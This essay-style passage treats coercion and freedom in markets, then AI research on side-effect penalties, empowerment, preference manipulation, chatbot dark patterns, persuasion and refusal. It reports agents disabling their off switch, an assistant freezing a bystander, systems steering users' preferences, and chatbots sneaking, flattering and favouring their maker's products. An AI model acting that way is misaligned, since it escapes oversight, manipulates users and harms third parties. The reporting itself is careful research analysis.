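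Suppose a second employer offers the worker a similar job. He now has an alternative to each employer, so he isn't subject to the will of either. Garnett accepts that competition reduces coercion in this way if the offers are acceptable to the worker. But his first condition is only that the job be the worker's sole way to avoid starving. If there are two equally dangerous mines, neither job meets this condition, though the worker still has to go down a mine. Garnett mentions the Marxist idea that capitalists as a class might have something like a will of their own, which would restore the coercion. It is simpler to say that the worker has no acceptable alternative, as Olsaretti would, and that no particular person is controlling him.

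The distinction also clarifies the dispute about the minimum wage. Garnett's example is a law with a fair penalty for drunk driving, which wrongs nobody but can still subject a driver to the state's will. Similarly, an economist might deny that the minimum wage coerces employers, since it violates none of their rights, while Klein says it does because the state threatens them. Both could be right if they use the word for different purposes, and asking them about "coercion" would not reveal this.

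### Markets in which nobody is giving orders

Garnett's account requires a person whose will the victim serves. Waheed Hussain thought that markets could threaten people's freedom without any such person. In *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), he argued that markets draw people into patterns of activity while bypassing their judgment about those patterns. He called markets potentially "authoritarian", but he thought they were the best way to coordinate production and didn't want to abolish them.

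Hussain compared the market to a maze in which a scientist opens and closes doors so that three mice keep meeting. Each mouse can always go more than one way, but the scientist controls the pattern. Prices and wages open and close doors for people in the same way. When Anna bids up the price of bread, she helps close a door for Ben, and his response changes somebody else's options. Since no scientist is in charge of the market, Hussain said control was spread throughout the system.

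In *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, Franklin-Hall (2025) doubts that this amounts to control. The scientist's aim has nothing to do with what the mice want. But an economy is efficient when nobody can get more of what they want without somebody else getting less, so its purpose depends on the aims of the people in it. Shoppers and workers also make choices that help them get what they care about, which the mice don't seem to do. People are not controlled merely because they end up in a pattern that none of them intended.

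Franklin-Hall finds better reasons for concern elsewhere in Hussain's book. One is that people can't tell from prices what caused them. Suppose car factories are closing while hospitals are hiring. People may be driving less and wanting more medical care, or foreign manufacturers may be undercutting the factories by polluting and mistreating their workers. A laid-off car worker can't tell which from the change in wages. She has been unlucky in the first case, but may have a complaint in the second.

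Heath objects that no economy with billions of participants could be fully transparent to all of them, and that airline passengers don't want to know the name of everyone who helped their flight leave on time. Franklin-Hall replies that Hussain was worried that citizens can't tell whether the overall pattern is justified, and wasn't asking for full transparency. This reading makes the complaint more reasonable, though a planned economy could be just as opaque to its citizens, or more so.

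A second problem is that prices don't respond to some important moral reasons. In Hussain's example, scientists at a drug company discover that its safety tests may be unreliable. The company ought to do more tests, but customers can't tell from the price of the drug whether it has done them. They will buy the drug either way, at least until something goes wrong, so the company can make money by selling it now.

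The third is competitive pressure, which comes closest to coercion. Hussain imagines a gym teacher who gets his pupils to run by setting up a soccer match and giving the winners higher grades, rather than by ordering them to run. A pupil who slows down gives the other team a chance to score, so everyone keeps running. In a market, even executives who give orders to thousands of employees are under this pressure. An oil executive may think it wrong to drill a new field, but if drilling is profitable, her shareholders may replace her, or a rival may drill and put her company out of business.

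The executive's rivals need not care whether she drills, so this isn't coercion in the narrow sense. Franklin-Hall also distinguishes competition from authority. When a teacher orders a pupil to run, the pupil is supposed to set aside his own opinion about whether running is worthwhile. He can keep that opinion when an opponent speeds up, but he has to run faster to win.

Not all such pressure is objectionable. Franklin-Hall thinks someone who has to work harder than she would like to keep her customers probably has no serious complaint, since other people would have stronger complaints about a system that protected her. She may have a serious complaint if competition leaves her with no chance of a secure job or of time outside work. This resembles the graded view, because whether she has a serious complaint depends on how important the lost options are and whether a fairer arrangement is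 available.

These problems also have different remedies, which a general complaint about coercion would obscure. Shoppers who don't know how farmers grow their coffee can learn this from a label, and some will pay more for coffee from a farm that treats its workers well. A pollution tax makes prices include a cost they had left out. Neither measure does much for an executive whose rivals will drill if she doesn't. Changing company law to let her give up some profit for moral reasons would relieve her of a legal duty to shareholders, but her rivals would still drill if she didn't.

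Hussain proposed dealing with the rivals through forums in which investors, workers, consumers and environmental groups would set rules for an entire industry. If the rules kept every oil company out of the field, the executive could leave it alone without losing business to a competitor. Franklin-Hall notes that such forums may be too utopian to set up. Hussain also wanted workers to have seats on company boards, as they do in Germany. Those seats might make a company pay more attention to moral reasons, but the company could still lose its customers to a cheaper competitor.

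## Measuring how an AI system changes what people can do, 2018–2026

Nobody could carry out Carter's count of possible movements for a real person, but researchers who train AI systems have got further by using artificial worlds small enough to count everything in. They count for a practical reason. In reinforcement learning, designers give points, called reward, for certain results, and a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as many as it can. If the designers reward the agent for crossing a room quickly and forget about the vase on the shortest path, the agent will learn to walk into the vase.

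An agent told to change nothing couldn't cross a room. Its designers could instead tell it not to take away anything that people could otherwise do, but then they have to choose a baseline for "otherwise". It might be what people could do before the agent arrived, or what they could do now if the agent stood still. Philosophers also have to choose a baseline when they distinguish threats from offers.

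Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from what the agent earns:

reward received = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, d measures how far the current state has departed from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, because the second it would save by knocking it over is worth less than the penalty. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette if the designers set a high enough reward for the omelette.

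### Counting what the agent can still reach

The simplest measure of departure from the baseline state is whether the agent could return to it. But an agent that has broken one vase can't return, so it receives the maximum penalty, and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to that penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore consider every state and not only the baseline. Let R(x, s) be the agent's ability to get from state x to state s. In the simplest version this is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't, and another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

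d = average over all s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Suppose a room has two vases, each intact or broken, and nothing else in it changes. That makes four states, and an agent that starts with both vases intact can reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only the two states in which that vase is broken, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, so d is 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

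The difference matters in a test where the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, and a slightly longer route leaves it retrievable. Agents with the simpler penalty took the shorter route, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states, in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a list of extra goals. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it keeps track of how well it could. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward it could collect for extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

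penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward received = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ has the same role as β. Suppose the agent could earn 10 and 6 on two extra goals by doing nothing now, and pushing a crate would change these to 4 and 8. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 16, so with λ at 0.67, the usual setting in the experiments, the push reduces the agent's reward by about a third of a point, compared with the one point it earned for reaching its main goal.

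Surprisingly, the extra goals could be random. The agents normally had 30 of them, but five were enough to produce careful behaviour in these small worlds. Turner and colleagues say this works because different goals need many of the same things. A robot that breaks a factory machine can no longer make anything that requires the machine, so the damage will show up with nearly any list of goals.

Relative reachability in its exact form requires comparing every pair of states, which is possible only in tiny worlds. Attainable utility preservation has lasted better. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces its extra goals with scoring functions of any kind and adjusts λ while the system runs to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen level.

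Both formulas count what the *agent* can still do, so they protect a person's options only when losing them would also reduce the agent's options. Suppose a household robot locks Ben's kitchen and keeps the only key. Because the robot can unlock the door, it can still reach every state it could before, including those in which Ben is cooking. Relative reachability without the discount for time therefore gives a penalty of zero, even though Ben can't get to his food. Turner and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to keep designers able to correct an agent after giving it the wrong goal. For that purpose, it makes sense to measure whether the agent could still do something else.

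### Three baselines and a plate of sushi

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. Inaction is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. Stepwise inaction, from Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent scores 1 if it always leaves the dish on the belt and 0 if it always knocks it off. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents given a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, measured from the starting state, scored 0.

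Adding a safety penalty made the agent worse because eating is irreversible. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can never make it whole again, as it was at the start. The penalty applies no matter who caused the loss, so the agent reduced it by taking the sushi away from the person.

The other two baselines fix this, since the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But the inaction baseline fails another test, in which the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase keeps counting as a departure from the baseline. The agent took the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt to break.

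| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when it began | Takes the dish | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase |

These results are for relative reachability with the time discount. Without the discount, an agent with the inaction baseline did not put the vase back, because moving a vase is reversible and so carried no penalty.

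Stepwise inaction passes both tests, but it has to allow for delayed effects. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end, so the agent has to predict what would happen if it did nothing after each choice. Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would crash the car. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

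The stepwise baseline also stops penalizing an effect after the step that causes it. Suppose a delivery robot parks across Ben's door. It receives a penalty when it parks, if blocking the door affects its own goals at all. From then on the blocked door is part of the baseline, so the robot receives no penalty for leaving it blocked. Anna's month of buying up all the bread raised the same problem. All three baselines describe only what was or what would have been, so none of them is a moral baseline.

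Designers or operators who can choose the baseline after the event can pick whichever one makes the system look harmless. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents, addresses this by contract. The parties agree beforehand which "null action" counts as doing nothing in each situation, and which records, permissions, messages and legal commitments count as part of the outside world. An action has a side effect if it changes the likely state of any of these compared with the null action, and the agent can't quickly and cheaply reverse the change by itself. The contract fixes the comparison, but people affected by the agent's actions may not be parties to it.

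According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects still typically uses inaction as its baseline. The paper also describes Kosoy's 2021 suggestion to compare an agent that can hand any decision over to a human with one that always does. This baseline seems closer to what people care about when they worry about losing control, but Kosoy meant it as a standard for judging how well an agent performs, not as a limit on its effects.

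### Why more options can count against an agent

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation counts both gains and losses. In this report's terms, the first penalises constraining the agent's own options, and the second penalises altering them.

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for increasing what it can do as well as for reducing it. Penalising increases seems perverse, but it is meant to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If people are about to shut the agent down, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do. A penalty that counts only losses gives it no reason to leave the switch alone.

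Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the off switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. But they note that counting all changes also makes it harder for an agent to do good. For example, an agent might be penalized for opening the equivalent of a second bread stall.

### Empowerment, and what a threat costs in bits

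Empowerment can measure a person's options directly. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the later state of the world, max I(A; S′). Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state after them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over A. Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom in games also uses mutual information.

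Suppose a person in a room can reach any of 8 positions, and any given plan of movement always leads to the same one. Someone who saw where the person ended up would know which of the 8 positions they had chosen. Identifying one of 8 options takes 3 yes-or-no questions, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a closed door leaves only 4 positions within reach, empowerment falls to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the floor is so slippery that the person slides to a random position whatever they do, empowerment is zero, even though all 8 positions remain possible.

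The number of bits depends only on how many positions the person can reach. If one door closes off 4 positions and another opens onto 4 new ones, the person still has 3 bits. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection with the sushi belt example. If an agent replaced the sushi with a vase, empowerment could stay the same even though someone would have no sushi to eat.

The measure gives some odd results when applied to the bread stall. Suppose Ben can choose whether to buy the last loaf and whether to mend Anna's fence.

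| What Anna does | Outcomes Ben can bring about | Ben's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | Loaf or no loaf, with the fence mended or unmended (4) | 2 bits |
| Buys the last loaf | No loaf, with the fence mended or unmended (2) | 1 bit |
| Threatens to buy it unless he mends the fence, and means it | All except a loaf with an unmended fence (3) | About 1.58 bits |
| Makes the same threat as a bluff | All 4 | 2 bits |

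Anna's threat reduces Ben's empowerment less than her ordinary purchase does, and her bluff doesn't reduce it at all, even if it frightens him into mending the fence. If she truthfully warns him that her hungry goats will leave her living on bread, he again has 1.58 bits, although she isn't trying to control him. If a thief takes the loaf after Ben has paid for it, he has 1 bit, the same as when Anna buys it fairly. Empowerment measures how much his options have changed, but not whether anyone threatened him, meant to control him or violated his rights.

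Power over someone doesn't reduce their empowerment if nobody uses it. A robot that could lock Ben in his room but never will leaves him with all 3 bits of empowerment, though Pettit would say that the robot's owner dominates him. Empowerment also may not reflect changes in cost. When a second stall lowers the price of bread, Ben can still bring about the same number of outcomes, so his empowerment doesn't change. Krakovna and colleagues admit a similar gap in relative reachability, since a state counts as within reach even if it is very hard to reach.

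Some researchers calculate empowerment from what a person is likely to do, rather than from the way of choosing that would give the highest value, and call the result effective empowerment. It would fall after the bluff, because Ben no longer considers leaving the fence alone, but it would also fall if he made up his mind on his own. A man who buys a loaf every morning because he loves bread has zero bits of effective empowerment over whether he buys one, even though nobody has done anything to him.

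### Assistants that know when to stop

Designers like empowerment because an assistant can increase it without knowing what a person wants. The usual alternative, guessing the person's goal and pursuing it, goes wrong when the guess is wrong. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for chat assistants, applies a similar idea to teaching. An assistant does well on one of its tests if it guides a student towards an answer without giving it away, partly because learning increases what the student can do later.

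Until recently, nearly all this work used simple simulated worlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often begin a long block of code well but then guess wrongly what the programmer intended, leaving the programmer to find and fix the mistake.

The researchers reasoned that people have little influence over what happens next while they type something predictable, such as the rest of a standard line, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. To train one, they cut programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to supply the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, which was 1 in 16 in the version that people later tested.

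Another language model, rather than human programmers, wrote the programs used for training, which were attempts at 4,138 competition problems. A model also played the programmer in a simulation, working through 554 problems. With one small assistant model, this training more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with the best alternative.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions.

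| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the study had only 18 participants, 14 of whom shared it. The 61 per cent who found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant could easily be due to chance. The figures also imply that people accepted fewer suggestions from it, about 17 each compared with 21. The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner, but weaker evidence that they could do more with it, because its results for people concern preferences and keystrokes rather than the range of programs they could go on to write.

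The method also relies on predictable text being unimportant. This is usually true, but a programmer may want an unusual version of a standard line, and an assistant that fills in the usual one has made a small decision for her. If she notices, she can delete it, much as an employee can leave a pension plan.

Ellis and colleagues also mention the danger that someone could train an agent to increase its *own* empowerment, which would make it seek power in general. They cite Jinyeop Song and colleagues (2025), who found that language-model agents with more effective empowerment did better at tasks on the web. If empowerment rises with task performance, an agent trained only to do tasks well might also gain more control over its surroundings.

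### Helping one person by shutting in another

An assistant that empowers its user may disempower someone else. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to increase only the user's empowerment or a similar measure. The user and the bystander each earned reward for reaching a star, in some worlds only after touching a key. They could stand on the star together, so both could succeed.

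In one world, boxes trap the user in a corner. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box along a narrow hallway, where the box shut the bystander in. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The user's gain therefore didn't require the bystander's loss, though it would have if Steiner were right that total freedom is constant. The assistant had no incentive to avoid trapping the bystander.

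In another world, the assistant had no body but could move any box and freeze the bystander for four turns. As training went on, it froze the bystander more and more, though nobody had rewarded it for this. A likely explanation is that people in these worlds can't walk through each other, so a wandering bystander makes the user's movements less predictable. Freezing the bystander gives the user more control over their own position.

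Yang and colleagues used four measures of options, including a simple count of the places the user could reach, and the bystander lost out under all of them. Allowing the assistant to push boxes but not pull them made it less useful to the user but not much less harmful to the bystander.

They then varied the positions of the key and the star in 110 ways, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This high rate is not very surprising, because the walls, the boxes and everyone's starting positions stayed the same, and an assistant that ignores people's goals is unlikely to behave differently when the goals move. In the four exceptions, the star was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box into place. Yang and colleagues say that they designed the layouts by hand and that the effect needs a bottleneck. The experiments show that such an assistant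 can disempower people without malice from anyone, but not how often this would happen in a real house or hospital.

An obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this assistant increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than before. The method would also be hard to apply in a crowd, since the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

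Adding people's bits together doesn't protect each person either, because the total can rise while one person loses, as it did when Ben gave Anna his oars. A hospital might want a rule that the assistant must never block a patient's way out, however much doing so would help the nurse. Such a rule would give the patient something like a right, and the designers would have to add it because it doesn't follow from the sum.

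### Systems that change what people want

All these measures track what people are able to do, but a system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than helping her with her diet. She ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

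Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by letting the person's scoring of events change over time, partly in response to the system. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates them at first and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. After n showings the total is 100 × (n − 2). A system that maximises this total will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he would not have wanted it to start.

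To say that the system influenced Bob, one has to say how his preferences would otherwise have developed, which again requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline, so a system influences someone's preferences if their likely course differs from what it would be if the system always did nothing. They admit that inaction is hard to define for a real product.

They then compare eight ways of deciding which preferences the system should serve.

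| Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system makes them easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | It can use any means to win approval by the end |
| Those the person started with | It can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping them to improve on these, and can still push them elsewhere |
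| Those of each moment, provided the system never alters them | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only those affected by the very next step | It can still use clickbait, and is less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide what people should want |
| All of them, so that none does worse than under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues compare the failure in the first row to recommendation systems that maximise clicks. The second row is similar to how companies often train chatbots, using people's ratings of finished answers, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

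A system that serves a person's original wishes can harm that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Such a system will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

The test in the last row is the most cautious. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theory. The same test would rule out much that is worthwhile. Suppose the system gives piano lessons to a child who hates the first one and then comes to love playing. The numbers could be the same as Bob's, yet most parents would want the lessons to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, in general, the mathematics alone may not determine which influence is acceptable. Lack of data is not the only reason, since their examples assume that the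 designers know everyone's preferences and how they will change.

Their examples are deliberately tiny. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) investigated the separate question of how much existing products affect people, using 1.5 million conversations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a later theoretical paper, extends the problem from individuals to populations. It examines how closely systems should follow people's values when circumstances change and people differ and influence one another.

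In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the idea that people have settled preferences for a system to discover. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and lasting values. They cite research suggesting that all of these change and that people form them partly through using tools and dealing with others. Even asking about a preference can alter it. They conclude that a system which structures how people interact is "never neutral", since any design makes some actions easier and others harder.

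This is the premise of the weaker argument from unavoidable influence, but Kanwal and Tran don't conclude that nobody can object. They want designers to govern the influence so that people's values stay coherent, well informed and free from manipulation, and remain ones they would endorse on reflection. Reflection is a less independent test than it may seem, because once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may reflect for a long time and be glad he became one.

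It would help to know what people thought beforehand about being influenced. A woman's preferences may change in the same way whether she asks an app to help her enjoy exercise or the app makes her enjoy it without asking her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent wishes about such changes, because each set of preferences scores events, not changes from one set of preferences to another. They suggest extending the model to do so. Alice's first request was such a wish, since she told the assistant in advance which of her later requests to refuse.

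## AI products and their users: steering, refusal and withdrawal, 2023–2026

An AI product can affect what its users do in four ways. It can arrange or recommend options, persuade users, or refuse requests, and its provider can restrict or withdraw it. The company that makes the product, not the user, usually decides which requests it will refuse. If Ben asks a chatbot where to buy bread, it might list a shop owned by its maker first, argue that he should give up bread, or decline to answer. The company might also have closed the service the day before.

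### Arranging and recommending

A list with the maker's shop at the top is choice architecture, like the order of food in a cafeteria. It doesn't constrain Ben, because he can still go to any shop he could have gone to before, and he may learn of others. Every list needs some order, so by the inevitability argument he can't object merely because this one has one. He can object if the chatbot falsely tells him that the other shops sell mouldy bread, which Pettit would count as interference.

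In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how readily chatbots use dark patterns, which are design features that get people to act against their own intentions, often for profit. They wrote some prompts by hand to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, used language models to produce more, and gave all 660 to 14 models, once each. Three of those models then judged the 9,240 replies, and human experts checked samples of the judgments.

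| Conduct | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
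| Brand bias | Making its maker's products look better than others | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% |

The average was 48 per cent, and individual models ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet such conduct, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke it and companies have since replaced all these models. One of the six categories covers misinformation that the user asked the chatbot to write, which doesn't manipulate the user, but leaving it out lowers the average only to about 47 per cent.

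Brand bias and sneaking most directly affect people's options. If Ben asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint to his landlord and it makes the complaint milder, he may send a letter he didn't mean to write. This isn't coercion, because he could read the letter first and nobody has threatened him, but is closer to what a dishonest secretary might do.

No users took part in the tests, so DarkBench can't show that a reply changed anyone's choice. It also can't show that anyone intended that effect. Kran and colleagues write that companies explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, but the researchers had no access to the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. Brand bias ranged from 1 per cent of replies for Mistral 7B to 64 per cent for GPT-4. A company might have trained its model to advertise, or the model might have learned to praise the company's products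 from its training text. Counting replies can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters for the definitions of coercion that require a purpose.

### Persuading

There is better evidence on whether chatbots can change what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

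The researchers tried hard to give the humans a chance against the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

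| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims, down from 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views.

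In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

None of this is coercion. Participants could still give nothing, and the conversation added no penalty for keeping the pound. The AI used no force and had nothing to threaten anyone with. As with pension defaults, the size of the effect doesn't make it coercive.

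How the AI moved people matters more than how far it moved them. If Ben learns something true about what the charity does with a pound, he chooses with better information. If the claim is false, the speaker has misrepresented one of his options, even though it might move him just as far. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and that whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had. So an experiment that measures only how far people move can't show whether they were informed or deceived.

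The researchers also can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They would then be responding to how many reasons there are rather than how good they are, though human debaters have long exploited the same habit.

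When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not carry over to people who would rather be left alone. But a system that talks to someone every day could influence them again before the effect of one conversation wears off.

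### Advice that people ask for

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade. In ordinary use, people often ask a chatbot what to think or do. Sharma and colleagues looked for problems with this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for three risks: that the user might form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that don't fit their own values, or take actions that don't fit them.

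Sharma and colleagues call this "situational disempowerment", which is different from the loss of options described in the research on empowerment. By their definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered within it, while a millionaire whose chatbot deceives her is not.

The severe forms were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, the user had apparently done something that didn't fit their values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, regretted it at once, and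 told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

These are rough estimates. The raters came within one level of a human's rating over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a rater could call a moderate case severe and still count as close. The estimates could also be too low, because people who regret a message may never return to the chatbot to say so.

The users mostly asked for the guidance they got, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to text back, and few argued with it. Claude usually agreed with beliefs they already held and seldom invented false ones. The conversations could still be harmful, but this makes them hard to describe as coercion.

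Garnett's account comes closest to covering the worst of these cases, since it allows for coercion through a false belief. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that his family is spying on him and that he will be safe only if he moves out tonight. If a swindler had told him this to get his house, Garnett would say the swindler coerced him. But Garnett also requires the coercer to have some reason that the victim doesn't share, and nothing in the study suggests anybody wanted these users to do anything in particular.

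The study also has no comparison group. Someone who left her husband after Claude called him toxic might have left him anyway, or a friend might have said the same thing. One can't tell how much Claude changed users' beliefs or actions without knowing what those would have been otherwise.

User ratings are not a reliable measure of whether conversations were good for people. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that those with a moderate or severe risk got higher approval than average. Approval was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief, as one would expect if they didn't know it was false. Users in the second group resemble Bob, who ends up pleased to be a conspiracy theorist. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings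 can't rely on them to discourage this kind of advice.

### Refusing

An assistant could avoid some of these problems by refusing to judge a user's husband or write her messages. She might then complain that it was limiting her choices. Whether she is right depends on what the refusal is compared with. She has lost nothing relative to having no assistant at all, but she has lost an option relative to last month, when it wrote her messages. If the comparison is with what the company owes her, the answer depends on what it promised and whether she needs the help urgently.

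On any of these baselines, a plain refusal doesn't coerce her in the narrow sense, because the assistant isn't demanding anything. It is like Jane declining to eat at the Thai restaurant with Peter. A refusal would be different if the company used it to get something from the user. Suppose an assistant holds the only copy of a woman's tax records and won't release them unless she buys a more expensive subscription. She could normally access her own records, so this is a threat, and with the tax deadline a day away it may well work.

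A refusal can also misrepresent the user's options. If Ben asks how to appeal against a parking fine and the assistant tells him that nobody can appeal, he will probably pay. He could ask someone else if it said only that it can't help with legal questions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under it, Claude should tell users what it won't help with, even when it can't give the reason, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

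Looking elsewhere works only if another provider will help. If one assistant refuses to write a campaign leaflet but five others will write it, Ben loses a few minutes. If all six run on the same model, they may all refuse, and he loses more. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that even if both sides in a political contest can use the best AI, the company that supplies it could tilt the result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. It would not have to threaten anyone. Pettit would ask what stops the company from doing this, whether or not it ever does.

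### Withdrawing: OpenAI and Cursor

A provider can also take away a product that people rely on. Cursor is a program for writing code with the help of AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final date.

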